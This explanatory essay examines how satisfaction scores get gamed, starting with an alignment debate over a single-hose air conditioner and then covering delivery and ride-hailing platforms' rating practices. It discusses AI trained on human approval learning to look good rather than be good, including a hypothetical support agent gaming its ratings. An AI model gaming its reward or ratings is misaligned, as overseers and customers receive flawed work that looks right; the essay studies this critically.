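Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about buyers who, unlike Nguyen's, don't see through the scores. Their test case was a portable air conditioner. One of them, John Wentworth, began the dispute with *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He had sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating, and the highest-rated new one had 4.7 stars, with only four one-star reviews out of 104.

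The unit had a single hose. It drew in air from the room, moved heat from one part of that air to the other, and blew the hot part out of the window. Outside air then leaked into the house to replace it, which on a hot day undid some of the cooling. A second hose would have avoided much of this by supplying outside air for the machine to heat and expel. Wentworth accepted that the unit cooled the room overall, but he called it "stupidly inefficient" and argued that buyers would have paid for a second hose if they had understood the problem. They felt cold air in front of the machine and didn't connect the machine with the warm air entering elsewhere. He found no review that mentioned the leak.

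Wentworth took this as evidence about AI trained on human judgements. If people label some bad results as good, training will favour those results along with the truly good ones. He argued that testing and correcting the system over several years wouldn't solve this, because people only correct problems they notice. He also expected AI eventually to optimise much harder than any manufacturer does, until nearly all the effort went into looking good. In the illustration above, B would be modest for the air conditioner and very large for the future AI.

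Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that people could paper over problems in AI even with plenty of time, but he thought the air conditioner was a poor example. He estimated the share of cooling lost to the missing hose as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

The exhaust carries heat out, and the air that replaces it brings some heat back. With exhaust at 130°F, outside air at 90°F and a room at 80°F, the loss is 10 / 50 = 20%. Allowing for errors in his inputs, Christiano put the typical figure at 25% to 30%. The product-review site Wirecutter recommended a single-hose model as its budget choice, and official efficiency ratings already included this loss.

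He then pointed out that buyers notice how cool the room feels, so most of the lost cooling already affects their ratings. The score is misleading only about the part they don't feel, such as extra heat in rooms they aren't using. He thought that part might be around 10%. The same distinction between what customers notice and what they don't matters for any satisfaction score. Some buyers might also reasonably prefer a cheaper machine that is easier to set up.

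Wentworth distrusted both outside sources. The official rating gave 80% of its weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, which makes a leak look almost harmless. Wirecutter had measured temperatures three and six feet from the machine, where the cold air came out. He also argued that there was still an incentive to sell flawed machines even though experts knew about the flaw, since ordinary buyers didn't.

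### The test and its result

To settle the question of efficiency, Wentworth published his test plan and predictions in advance in *Preregistration* (2022). He would fit a cardboard second hose to his single-hose unit, run it with and without that hose on a hot day, and average the temperature at nine points in a bedroom. The main measure was how much cooler the room became than the air outdoors.

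He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and he thought a doubling was most likely. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33% to 43%, because eliminating a 25% loss of cooling would increase cooling by 1 / 0.75 − 1 = 33%, and eliminating a 30% loss would increase it by 43%.

The actual increase was smaller than either of them had predicted. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives these figures:

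| Fan setting | Cooler than outdoors, one hose | Cooler than outdoors, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

However, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner switched off. Either the room was still warming up or cooler neighbouring rooms were affecting it. Much of the difference Wentworth had planned to measure therefore had nothing to do with the air conditioner.

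He then compared the indoor temperatures with those in the switched-off test. On the high setting, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which is the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it in advance, and it is sensitive to the choice of baseline. The switched-off test took place in the evening, when it was several degrees cooler outdoors. Subtracting the 13.1°F from each of the original differences accounts for this. The results on the high setting are then 5.6°F and 9.1°F, an improvement of about 63%. On the low setting the improvement is 28%, so the experiment is compatible with a wide range of answers.

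Christiano said that the test had not meaningfully changed his best guess. Other commenters had found errors in his estimate. The exhaust was closer to 100°F than 130°F, which made the loss larger. But pushing air out of a house partly reduces the ordinary outward leakage instead of drawing in more air, which made the loss smaller. Humidity increased it again, because the machine has to dry the incoming air as well as cool it. Christiano's closing summary, which Wentworth endorsed, put the best estimate on paper at a loss of about 40% and said the loss was "too hard to measure" physically. With a 40% loss, adding a second hose would increase cooling by about 67%, which is above Wentworth's 50% threshold but less than double.

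### What the two sides concluded about AI

Wentworth kept his original view. A second hose cost at most $20 on a machine priced at $300 to $500, which he thought was an obvious bargain unless the improvement was well below 30%. He reasoned that if he could find one popular product with a serious flaw that most buyers missed, such products couldn't be very rare. He thought there were probably also flaws that nobody yet knew enough to recognise, and he expected these to be the main source of catastrophic risk from AI. But he now put even more weight on the idea that a chosen metric will fail to capture what its designer had in mind, especially on the first attempt. He also said he was slightly concerned that he was avoiding evidence against his own theory.

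Christiano thought the episode had little bearing on alignment. He saw it as an example of how Wentworth's circle habitually overstates how badly society handles its problems, which are often real but messier and smaller than claimed. His own mistakes about the hose also made him expect that he had overlooked similarly important points in his reasoning about AI.

Some commenters doubted that buyers were making a mistake. One pointed out that the single-hose unit had cooled the bedroom to a comfortable temperature. Another found that only three of the 694 air conditioners with hoses at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses. Choosing a single-hose unit could be sensible in a country with few hot days. A commenter who had worked on energy-efficiency rules replied that even there, a small two-hose unit would probably give more cooling for the same money.

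The experiment could not have settled the argument about ratings even if it had gone perfectly. It measured the total effect of the missing hose, but the argument was about how much of that effect buyers failed to notice and whether they would have paid to remove it. Testing this would mean telling some buyers about the leak before they chose or rated a machine, and comparing them with buyers who didn't know. A delivery company faces the same problem if it wants to know whether its support agent is gaming its score. Finding that the agent often fails to solve problems isn't enough, because customers may already be giving it lower ratings for that.

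A test of one product also can't show how common the problem is. Sam Marks planned to revise his views modestly after the test, and wrote in a comment on the preregistration that a proper study would examine many top-rated goods and services for serious side effects missing from customers' opinions. Another commenter, abramdemski, agreed with Wentworth about air conditioners but thought the argument from them to AI was weak. Manufacturers respond slowly to sales and reviews, whereas training can adjust a system directly towards whatever people approve of. Experiments on assistants trained on users' reactions provide more direct evidence about this kind of training.

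Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) and traced it to how easy it is to check whether work is good. For example, someone with a badly positioned desk and screen adjusts without noticing, gets a sore neck hours later, and may never connect the pain to the setup. Delegating safety research to AI makes sense if checking is generally easy, but if most work is like the desk and screen, people who delegate will receive results that look right and have important flaws.

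Some people who replied rejected this account of Christiano's position. They said he had claimed only that checking work is easier than producing it, and that this can be true even when checking is hard. For example, it is easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth answered that his argument didn't require most properties to be hard to check, only one that was essential for safety.

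## How platforms and sellers can raise scores without improving service

A delivery company can raise its satisfaction score while the food, the couriers and the waiting times stay the same. It can do this by changing which customers it asks, which ratings it counts, what arrival time it promises, how it responds when an order goes wrong, and what it offers people for rating. Managers can adjust these software settings by hand or leave them to A/B tests or a trained system. Each setting also has honest uses, so judging whether a company is gaming its score takes care.

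### Asking fewer unhappy customers

Suppose that of 100 orders, 80 go well and would earn five stars, while 20 go badly and would earn two. If 40% of each group leave a rating, the company receives 32 fives and 8 twos:

(32 × 5 + 8 × 2) / 40 = 4.40

This is also the average it would get if everyone rated. Now suppose the app shows its prompt less often after signs of trouble, such as a late arrival or a refund request, and only 10% of the unhappy customers rate. The company receives 32 fives and 2 twos:

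(32 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 34 ≈ 4.82

The service has not changed. If both groups were equally likely to rate, the company would have to cut bad orders from 20 in every 100 to about 6 to reach 4.82. The number of ratings falls only from 40 to 34, so a manager tracking it might not notice anything odd.

Many businesses used to do something similar, known as review gating. They asked customers privately how things had gone, then sent the happy ones to a public review site and the unhappy ones to customer service. GatherUp, a company that helps businesses collect reviews, compared about 10,000 business locations before and after it switched gating off. According to Search Engine Land (2019), the locations' average Google rating fell only from 4.66 to 4.59, while the number of Google reviews grew from over 32,000 to more than 53,000.

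That drop of 0.07 stars is far smaller than the 0.42 in the example. One likely reason is that gating couldn't stop an angry customer from going to Google unprompted. The comparison also had no control group, and GatherUp had a commercial interest in showing its clients that they would lose little by asking everyone. Still, the figures suggest that selective asking doesn't always have a large effect.

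Asking customers for reviews can raise a business's score even when it doesn't pick out the happy ones. In 2012, TripAdvisor introduced a programme that lets hotels email guests to request a review (HKUST, 2025). Wang (2026) describes a study of more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels, which compared each hotel's TripAdvisor reviews with its reviews on Expedia, where hotels had no such tool. Hotels that started asking received 34.3% more reviews a month, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars. Reviews from guests who hadn't been sent a request fell by 15.5%. The requested reviews were vaguer and 16.9% shorter, with more about courteous staff and less about parking or internet speed.

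Wang regards the higher ratings as inflated, but they could be closer to the truth if the guests who used to write reviews without a reminder were unusually annoyed. Settling this requires a separate measure of how the guests' stays went, because comparing ratings with other ratings can't show which are more accurate.

An app may have good reasons to hold back a rating request. Someone who has just reported an allergic reaction shouldn't be asked for a rating, and customers know more about a meal after eating it than when it arrives. The practice becomes gaming when the decision to ask depends on how the order went and the company still presents the average rating as representing all its orders.

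### Which ratings count

The company also chooses how to turn ratings into a score. DoorDash's deletion of low ratings on late batched orders is one such choice, and the weight given to old ratings is another. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, by Aziz, Li and Telang, describes a food-delivery platform in a large Asian city where a restaurant rating counted in full for 15 days, then lost a tenth of its original weight every 15 days, and stopped counting after 150 days.

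Suppose a restaurant has 100 ratings averaging 3.0 from 18 weeks ago, which now have a weight of 0.2, and 100 ratings averaging 4.5 from last week. Its simple average is 3.75, but its weighted average is

(0.2 × 3.0 + 1 × 4.5) / 1.2 = 4.25

If the restaurant has hired a better chef, the 4.25 score is the better guide for someone ordering tonight. But a platform that chose the formula because it raises restaurants' scores would be gaming the ratings, even though customers really gave every rating it uses.

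### A neighbourhood where ratings rose overnight

The same platform provides the most direct evidence of what happens when displayed ratings rise but the food doesn't change. Its ratings had bunched together. In one neighbourhood, 35 of the 48 restaurants showed between 4.1 and 4.3 stars. So the platform had adjusted the displayed ratings to spread them out, which also lowered their average.

About 16 months later, in April 2017, it worked with Aziz and colleagues to undo this adjustment in one fairly isolated neighbourhood of 48 restaurants, while keeping it in the rest of the city. The average displayed rating in that neighbourhood rose from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, and the number of different ratings displayed fell from 12 to 8.

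Aziz and colleagues compared how customers' behaviour changed in the affected neighbourhood with how it changed elsewhere in the city. They had records of about 1.5 million orders from 2,244 restaurants by 198,044 customers, 3,753 of whom had ordered from that neighbourhood before the switch. This is a quasi-experiment, because the researchers chose the area for its isolation rather than at random. Changing the ratings of randomly chosen restaurants would have shown customers two kinds of rating side by side. As a check, the researchers compared the affected customers with a "synthetic" group, a weighted mix of customers elsewhere whose earlier behaviour matched theirs.

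| Outcome over the next four weeks | Main estimate | Synthetic comparison, with range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per customer | +3.5% | +5.9% (−6.0% to +19.2%) |
| New restaurants tried by customers who ordered | −7% | −24.9% (−40.3% to −5.6%) |

Higher ratings probably made the app look more attractive than cooking or eating out, but the increase in orders is only weakly significant in the main analysis and not significant in the check. The evidence that customers tried new restaurants less often is stronger, although the two estimates of the drop differ widely. When most restaurants have nearly the same rating, customers have less information for judging an unfamiliar one, so a familiar one looks safer.

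Sales also became more concentrated. A restaurant with 1,000 orders before the switch gained about 21 orders a week relative to similar restaurants elsewhere, while one with 100 gained about two. This hurts new restaurants and can also hurt the platform, because its most popular restaurants could negotiate to pay little or no commission.

The study lasted only a month after the switch, and customers might eventually give less weight to the higher numbers. Since only one neighbourhood changed, some other local event in those weeks could also have affected the results. Restaurants probably weren't responsible for the results, as the average bill hardly changed and they had little time to respond.

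After the study, the platform restored the higher ratings across the city and eventually the whole country, because they led to more purchases, which it wanted at that stage of its growth. Its managers did this even though they knew the higher ratings were less useful for choosing a restaurant. It's hard to call this deception, since the higher ratings were closer to what customers had given.

### Rounding up to the next half star

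Some review sites round an average to the nearest half star, so a business with 4.24 shows 4 stars and one with 4.26 shows 4.5. A single good review can be worth a lot to a business just below a rounding threshold. *Chasing Stars* (Hunter, 2020) examined how American car-repair shops respond to this rounding, using about 10 million invoices and the Yelp reviews of 1,388 shops.

More shops had average ratings just above the rounding thresholds than chance would explain, and fewer had averages just below. About 1.57% of customers left a review when a shop's average was close to a threshold, compared with 1.25% at other times. The figure was 2.07% near the threshold between 4.5 and 5 stars. Shops close to a threshold also did fewer of the kinds of repair that had earned them low ratings in the past.

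Hunter proposes two explanations. A shop may try harder, for example by explaining the fault more patiently, and earn a higher rating through better service. Or it may turn away jobs that tend to end in complaints, which protects its average but leaves customers with awkward repairs to find another mechanic. Hunter could see the mix of repairs in the invoices but had to infer the extra effort from a model. In that model, shops make more effort when the site displays finer differences in their ratings.

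Rounding can still be fair, because many small differences between averages are noise, and showing 4.26 and 4.24 in full may suggest more precision than the ratings have. Gaming begins when a site chooses where to put the rounding cutoffs or which businesses to move above them.

The timing of publication can also affect ratings. The home-rental company Airbnb once published each review as soon as someone submitted it, which let guests and hosts reward or punish each other. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment that reduced this behaviour by hiding reviews until both sides had written theirs. Ratings fell as a result, so a manager who judged the change by the average rating would have rejected it.

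### Promising a later arrival

*Setting Customer Expectation in Service Delivery* models customers as satisfied if a delivery seems faster than the company promised. A company can therefore please them by speeding up its couriers or, more cheaply, by promising slower delivery.

Xie, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces*, looked for this effect in the records of a major food-delivery platform. Customers were more likely to order again from both the platform and the same restaurant when their food came earlier than the estimate, and less likely to when it came late. One early or late order had less effect on customers whose previous deliveries had been consistent.

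A longer estimate also puts some people off ordering. Xie and colleagues concluded from further analysis and an online experiment that the gain in later orders outweighs this loss, and they recommend cautious estimates for suitable groups of customers. They measured repeat orders, so the study is only indirect evidence that padding raises star ratings, but relief at an early arrival could plausibly affect both.

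Competition limits how much a platform can pad its delivery estimates. As UCLA Anderson Review points out in an article on Chinese meal delivery, customers who see too long an estimate can switch to a faster service. A platform can add more padding if it has few rivals or if its rivals also pad their estimates.

Padding isn't always bad for customers. Suppose half of comparable orders arrive within 35 minutes, 80% within 45 minutes and 99% within an hour. An estimate of 35 minutes would be wrong in the annoying direction half the time. If a customer minds each minute of lateness four times as much as each minute of earliness, the estimate that minimises the expected annoyance is the one that

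4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

of orders meet, which is 45 minutes. The customer would choose this estimate too if they understood the odds.

If a platform quoted an hour for every delivery, nearly every order would arrive early, and the platform might earn more stars. But the estimate would mislead someone deciding whether they have time to eat before a film, and someone who gets home at 8 for an 8 o'clock delivery may find the food cold on the doorstep. An honest estimate helps customers plan, and the company would still show it if early arrivals didn't affect its scores. It's a bad sign if the software predicts 45 minutes for its own scheduling but shows customers 60, or adds more time for customers who tend to leave harsh ratings.

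A platform can also show its uncertainty by giving a time range. Research described by Chicago Booth found that customers prefer a range to a single estimate, provided the range isn't too wide. Customers learn more from "between 35 and 45 minutes" than from "60 minutes", and the company has less room to create a pleasant surprise by delivering early.

### Apologies, coupons and refunds

After an order goes wrong, the company can still influence what the customer does next. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) tested several responses on 1.5 million riders of the ride-hailing company Uber. Riders with unusually late trips went on to spend 5% to 10% less with Uber than similar riders who arrived on time.

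Riders entered the experiment after a trip that was among the latest 5% in their city, which usually meant arriving at least 10 to 15 minutes after the original estimate. An hour later, they received no apology, a basic apology, one that admitted Uber's estimate had been wrong, or one that promised to do better. Some riders in each group also received a $5 coupon. Uber then tracked all the riders' spending for 84 days.

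The coupon by itself raised spending over the following week by about 1.5%, after subtracting its cost. Apologies without a coupon had no clear effect at first and seemed to become slightly harmful over the following months. Repeating apologies was worse. Among riders who had three late trips, those who got a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues suggest that people treat an apology as a promise and feel let down when the company breaks it. They also report that in an experiment at Via, another ride-hailing company, a $5 credit after a bad ride helped, while words alone showed no benefit.

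An older experiment on eBay measured ratings rather than spending, and an apology persuaded more customers to withdraw their ratings than an offer of money did. In *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) worked with a large German seller whose customers could withdraw a rating if both sides agreed. They randomly assigned 632 customers who had left a neutral or negative rating to receive an email that asked them to withdraw it and offered either an apology or money.

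| Offer | Share who withdrew the rating |
|---|---|
| Apology | 44.8% |
| €2.50 | 19.3% |
| €5 | 22.9% |

Suppose 975 of a seller's 1,000 ratings are positive. That score of 97.5% is below the 98% that eBay then required for its "PowerSeller" badge. If 11 of the 25 dissatisfied customers accept an apology and withdraw their ratings, the seller's score rises to 975 out of 989, or 98.6%, and the seller regains the badge without improving its goods or delivery times. eBay had abolished this kind of withdrawal by the time Abeler and colleagues published their results.

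Halperin and colleagues offer two reasons for the different results. Withdrawing a rating takes a customer almost no effort, whereas taking another trip costs money. The eBay seller also offered payment in exchange for a withdrawal, which may have looked like a bribe, while Uber's coupon was a gift. The two experiments took place a decade apart in different businesses, so the comparison is tentative. But if delivery customers behave the same way, an AI support agent trained on ratings would learn to apologise, while one trained on later spending would learn to send vouchers.

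Compensation is often good service. A customer who paid for a dessert that never came should get the money back, and if a prompt refund leads to a higher rating, the company has earned it. But compensation can raise scores without improving service if a refund depends on the customer changing a rating, or if the software directs compensation mainly to the people most likely to rate. Two customers with the same missing dessert should get the same refund, whether or not they rate their orders.

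### Paying for ratings

Hunter mentions hearing of a driver who gave passengers $5 for a five-star review. That is gaming, but a payment can bias ratings even when the customer is free to leave a bad one. In *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) sold identical USB drives on eBay and offered some buyers $1 or $2 for honest feedback of any kind. They shipped some drives promptly and deliberately waited two weeks to ship others.

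All the feedback on prompt deliveries was positive. After slow deliveries, the results were:

| Payment offered | Buyers who left feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| $1 | 12 of 16 | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| $2 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 11 (91%) |

These samples are so small that two or three different answers would change the percentages a lot. Cabral and Li think that buyers were returning a kindness. But the drives sold for an average of only $3.82, so a $2 payment was also a large discount, and some buyers may have been rating the low price. Either way, the seller got better feedback for the same slow delivery.

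Airbnb's own payments for reviews had the opposite effect. Between 2014 and 2016, it selected guests who had stayed at places with no reviews and had not left a review within about eight or nine days. It offered some of them a $25 coupon for a review, good or bad, and sent the others an ordinary reminder. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) found that the coupon raised the share of guests who left a review by 53% and lowered the average rating.

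The coupon seems to have prompted reviews from guests who would otherwise have kept quiet about a disappointing stay. Because it came from Airbnb, guests had no reason to thank the host with extra stars. This makes it a good model for a legitimate payment. A delivery platform could offer a small credit to a random selection of customers who hadn't rated, and give it to them regardless of the rating they gave.

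Cabral and Li describe how the Chinese marketplace Taobao began letting sellers pay for feedback in 2012. An algorithm decided which buyers earned the money by checking whether their comments were detailed and covered the product's main features, so even a scathing review could qualify. Because the money came from the seller, buyers may still have felt some pressure to be kind.

More honest reviews don't necessarily help later customers. In Airbnb's experiment, the extra reviews had no detectable effect on the total number of nights hosts sold, and guests' later stays went no better. Fradkin and Holtz attribute this partly to the fact that most places would soon have received other reviews anyway, and partly to the way Airbnb displayed its stars. Airbnb showed no star rating until a place had three ratings, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star. If one guest gave four stars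 and the next four gave five, the average was 4.8, which Airbnb displayed as 5.

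## How ratings steer drivers and couriers

Ratings also change how drivers and couriers work, because platforms remove those whose scores stay too low. When a customer rates a trip, the software updates the worker's recent average and sends a warning if it is near the minimum. The worker can then try to please the next customers, but loses access to the app if the average doesn't recover.

### From a low rating to deactivation

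In the United States, Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings and sets a separate minimum for each city. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), workers below the minimum can lose access to all or part of the app. Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a presentation for Minnesota, lists a minimum of 4.5 for Minneapolis–St Paul, which was then the lowest in the country. Drivers who fell below it had to take a course before they could return, and Uber removed them permanently if they did not then raise their average within several trips.

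DoorDash requires couriers to keep an average of at least 4.2 over their last 100 ratings. It makes them responsible for watching that average and treats a warning as a courtesy. Lyft drivers are at risk if their rating falls below about 4.6, according to the driver-run site Ridesharing Driver, but the figure is unofficial.

The fewer ratings an average includes, the more each one affects it. An Uber driver whose average is 0.3 above the minimum could have 37 five-star ratings replaced by one-star ratings without falling below it, but a DoorDash courier with the same margin could have only seven replaced. Ratings are so inflated that a worker who got four stars from every customer, which sounds like a good score, would fall below both the Minneapolis minimum and DoorDash's and could be removed.

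*Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) describes the full sequence of stages that Uber used in Chicago in 2017. A driver reached each stage only if their averages over the last 500 and the last 50 ratings were both below the limit.

| Stage | Limit | Rated trips required |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 4.6 | 25 since the first trip |
| Second warning | 4.5 | 25 since the first warning |
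| Temporary deactivation | 4.4 | 25 since the second warning |
| Return to the app | – | Driver completes a course |
| Final warning | 4.4 | 25 since returning |
| Permanent deactivation | 4.4 | 25 since the final warning |

A new driver could go through all of this in 125 rated trips. Riders rated 29.8% of trips, so 125 ratings would typically take about 420 trips. They had rated around 60% until late 2016, when Uber stopped showing a rating screen after every trip. Few drivers came close to removal. Drivers with an average below 4.6 made 7.4% of the trips, and those below 4.4 made 1.3%.

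### Harsh riders and unlucky drivers

A single rating depends much more on the rider than on the driver. Athey and colleagues found that, among people with more than 20 trips, differences between riders accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, and differences between drivers for less than 5%. Most of the rest was unexplained.

Averaging reduces this noise, but slowly. If drivers account for 4.6% of the variation in single ratings and everything else is random, the share of noise in an average of 25 ratings is

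(0.954 / 25) / (0.046 + 0.954 / 25) ≈ 45%

With 500 ratings it falls to about 4%. An established driver's average is therefore fairly reliable, but a driver who gets a warning after 25 rated trips may just have had several harsh riders.

### What riders reward

Uber also measured driving in a way that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Its app collected telemetry from drivers' phones, recording location, speed and acceleration every two seconds, and estimated whether the phone was mounted or in the driver's hand. The 2019 draft of the study covered 7.8 million trips in early 2017 on UberX, Uber's standard service, and 164,000 licensed taxi trips booked through the app. According to Savchuk's *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (2025), the final version covers about 6.9 million UberX trips.

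Most of the rated UberX trips received five stars, but enough received fewer to show what riders disliked. Athey and colleagues compared trips by the same driver, adjusting for route and time of week. Riders gave higher ratings when the driver braked and accelerated gently, left the phone alone and kept to a steady, moderate speed. Typical drivers went faster on the quickest stretches than riders preferred. However, a trip that took longer than expected predicted a low rating better than any measure of speed, braking or phone use.

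Athey and colleagues then built a driving score, the number of stars their model predicts from telemetry alone. The telemetry doesn't depend on riders' opinions, but the model learned how to weight it from their ratings. The score therefore measures how well someone drives by passengers' standards, which overlap with safety but may leave out danger to people outside the car.

### What changed after a warning

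Drivers' ratings rose by about 0.11 stars after a warning, according to the 2019 draft. Their driving score rose by only 0.0006 stars. Since both figures are in stars, the driving that the phone could measure accounts for roughly

0.0006 / 0.11 ≈ 0.5%

of the improvement.

Drivers may have earned some of the rest through better service, such as a cleaner car or a friendlier manner. They may also have asked more passengers for five stars. Luck probably contributed too, because drivers tend to get warnings after a run of harsh riders, and the next riders are likely to be more ordinary. Luck of this kind matters less for the driving score, since the warnings depended on stars, not telemetry.

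The clearest changes in driving after a warning were in phone use. Drivers were more likely to mount their phones and less likely to hold them, each by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Hard braking hardly changed. The effects on phone use were small, but they lasted after drivers had raised their average ratings enough to leave the warning process.

The final version of the study also reports that warned drivers kept steadier speeds, took more efficient routes, and picked up and dropped off riders closer to where they wanted. Savchuk reports that the drivers Uber removed for low ratings had been significantly worse than average by telemetry. So the ratings did identify some bad drivers, and warnings improved the driving of some others. But a manager who saw only the extra 0.11 stars would have greatly overestimated how much the driving had changed.

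### Telling drivers how they drive

Uber also ran a randomised experiment on a direct way to improve driving. Some drivers got a new dashboard in the app that showed their behaviour on individual trips and particular stretches of road, while a control group kept the weekly telemetry summary that drivers already received.

Access to the dashboard raised the average driving score by 0.0002 stars, which was only weakly significant. Among the 10% of drivers who drove worst before the experiment, it raised the score by 0.0015 stars, more than twice the average effect of a warning. Athey and colleagues found no significant change in any individual measure, such as braking. Results from other cities were mixed, with a stronger effect in San Francisco and no sign of one in New York.

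The dashboard therefore seems to help mainly drivers with the most room to improve. It also gives them more useful information than a star rating does. They can act on learning that they brake hard at a particular junction, but they have to guess why their average rating fell from 4.63 to 4.62.

### Faster trips at rush hour

The 2019 draft concluded that UberX drivers drove better than taxi drivers. The February 2025 revision, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, withdrew that claim and described the two groups as comparable. UberX drivers did better on speeding, sudden braking and acceleration, and convenient stopping places, while taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. The 2019 draft had left out routes because Uber didn't calculate expected times and distances for taxis.

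Chicago's taxi drivers had to take a two-week course and pass a licensing exam, while UberX drivers needed only an online background check and the usual documents. Athey told Savchuk that regulators might be able to replace some licensing rules with checks on performance. The comparison partly supports this idea, but the two groups of drivers also differed in their finances and backgrounds, and the researchers did not measure crashes.

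The draft also compared the two services at different times of day. Outside rush hour, UberX trips had 0.27 standard deviations fewer hard accelerations than similar taxi trips and 0.06 less hard braking. In the morning rush, when passengers were most likely to be in a hurry, these gaps shrank to 0.21 and 0.02, and the difference in braking was no longer statistically significant. On the slowest stretches, UberX drivers went from slightly slower than taxi drivers to slightly faster, though their driving was still no rougher on average.

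Athey and colleagues interpret this as drivers catering to riders. Riders rewarded speed more in their morning ratings, which fits that explanation. Riders whose other trips had been fast also tended to get fast trips, especially in the morning rush. Some may have asked their drivers to hurry, or they may just have taken the same commute every day.

Catering to a passenger is good service if it doesn't make anyone else worse off. But a driver who accelerates hard to get someone to work on time may put a nearby cyclist in more danger, and the cyclist doesn't rate the trip. The study doesn't show whether the faster trips put anyone at risk.

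Uber has since given telemetry a larger role in its rules. In July 2025, it promised drivers in Colorado that it would never use phone-sensor data to trigger an account review. The February 2026 policy dropped this promise and lists sensor data showing serious violations, such as driving unusually far above the speed limit, among the reasons a driver can lose access. The data can also protect drivers. If passengers' complaints trigger a review, Uber may check whether the phone recorded safer driving than they described.

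### How workers protect their scores

The telemetry can't show how drivers choose passengers or what they say to passengers. Two management researchers, Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman, studied this by joining platforms as both workers and customers, Cameron for three years on a ride-hailing app and Rahman for four years on a freelance marketplace. They also interviewed people and read online discussions, and on the marketplace they read private messages between freelancers and clients.

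Workers had the most control before a job began, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022). Some drivers cancelled on passengers who seemed likely to leave a bad rating, and some freelancers demanded five stars before they would start. During a job, workers offered discounts for high ratings. Freelancers asked friendly clients to split one project into several contracts so the client could rate them several times. Others abandoned a job that was going badly and gave up the pay to avoid the rating. Afterwards, workers could only dispute a low rating or rate the customer badly in return, and neither was likely to get the worker's low rating removed.

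Cancelling on difficult passengers can raise an average substantially. Suppose 90 of a driver's next 100 passengers would give five stars and the other ten would give three. If the driver accepts everyone and they all rate, the average is 4.80. If the driver spots eight of the ten and cancels, it becomes

(90 × 5 + 2 × 3) / 92 ≈ 4.96

The eight passengers wait longer for another car, but their annoyance doesn't affect the first driver's average rating. Some of them may only have looked difficult. The fieldwork shows that workers use such tactics, but not how often.

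In shops and restaurants, managers can pass the pressure on to staff. Sixth Tone's *Star Power* describes a barista at the tea chain Chagee in Ganzhou, China. A customer complained that she seemed unfriendly because she hadn't looked up while taking the order. Her manager threatened to deduct 15% of her daily wages, about 30 yuan ($4), unless she resolved the complaint. The customer deleted the review after the barista called several times to apologise, paid for a bubble tea herself and offered two coupons. She also got friends to place orders and praise her by name. A month at 4.9 stars could earn her a bonus of 100 to 150 yuan.

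Former employees alleged that Chagee allowed only three negative reviews per 10,000 orders. The company denied enforcing such a limit or requiring staff to get reviews removed, but said some managers might press employees to do so because of performance bonuses.

Another owner told Sixth Tone that she had required each of her noodle shops in Shenzhen to collect at least six positive reviews a day. She later stopped using reviews to evaluate employees and closed her delivery service after a customer repeatedly used the same photo to claim there were foreign objects in the food. Her rating fell from a peak of 4.8 to 3.8, but regular customers have kept her one remaining shop going. These are individual accounts about shop workers rather than couriers, but a courier with a rating to protect has similar reasons to apologise, plead or pay.

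### Prejudice and misplaced blame

Averaging more ratings doesn't help if customers mark some workers down because of who they are. Suppose a driver's service would earn an average of 4.55, but one passenger in ten takes off a star because of the driver's accent. The average falls to 4.45, below a minimum of 4.5. The gap would look like a real difference in service because the bias recurs trip after trip.

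The law professor Noah Zatz argues that ratings can let a company discriminate without considering a worker's race. A taxi firm that hired more white drivers because customers preferred them would be discriminating intentionally. If the firm instead removes the drivers whom customers rate lowest, it can produce the same result while claiming that it treated everyone alike. Zatz cites an internal study at the marketing company WordStream, where customer satisfaction ratings strongly favoured male representatives over female ones even though other performance measures did not.

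Zatz suggests that platforms look for prejudice in customers' comments and discount ratings from people with suspicious patterns. Uber now says it excludes ratings from "overly negative or biased riders". A passenger who gives most drivers five stars and immigrants four is harder to detect than someone who gives everybody one star, because no single rating looks unusual. The protection against abusive riders that Uber described in 2023 covered only their one- and two-star ratings, so a similar rule would miss this passenger.

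If one group of drivers has lower ratings than another but telemetry shows that both drive equally well, the platform has a reason to investigate. This wouldn't prove prejudice, since ratings also reflect conversation and cleanliness. The platform would also need to know which drivers belonged to which group. In *Fired by an App* (2023), a study of deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers, only a small portion of drivers said that the companies had adequately addressed their concerns about discrimination.

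Customers also blame workers for problems the workers can't control. Uber's 2023 rules removed ratings that came with complaints about price, traffic, bad maps or mechanical problems. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) repeats that such ratings don't count and says that a person reviews every appeal. But the software can exclude a rating only if the reason for it is recorded. If a passenger gives three stars out of anger about the fare and leaves no comment, the software can't distinguish that rating from a three-star rating for the driving.

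### Costs that customers don't rate

If only customers rate their satisfaction, an automated system can raise the score by making workers' jobs worse, because customers enjoy faster delivery and don't see its effect on the courier. DoorDash's published dispatch reward includes excess courier time as well as delivery time.

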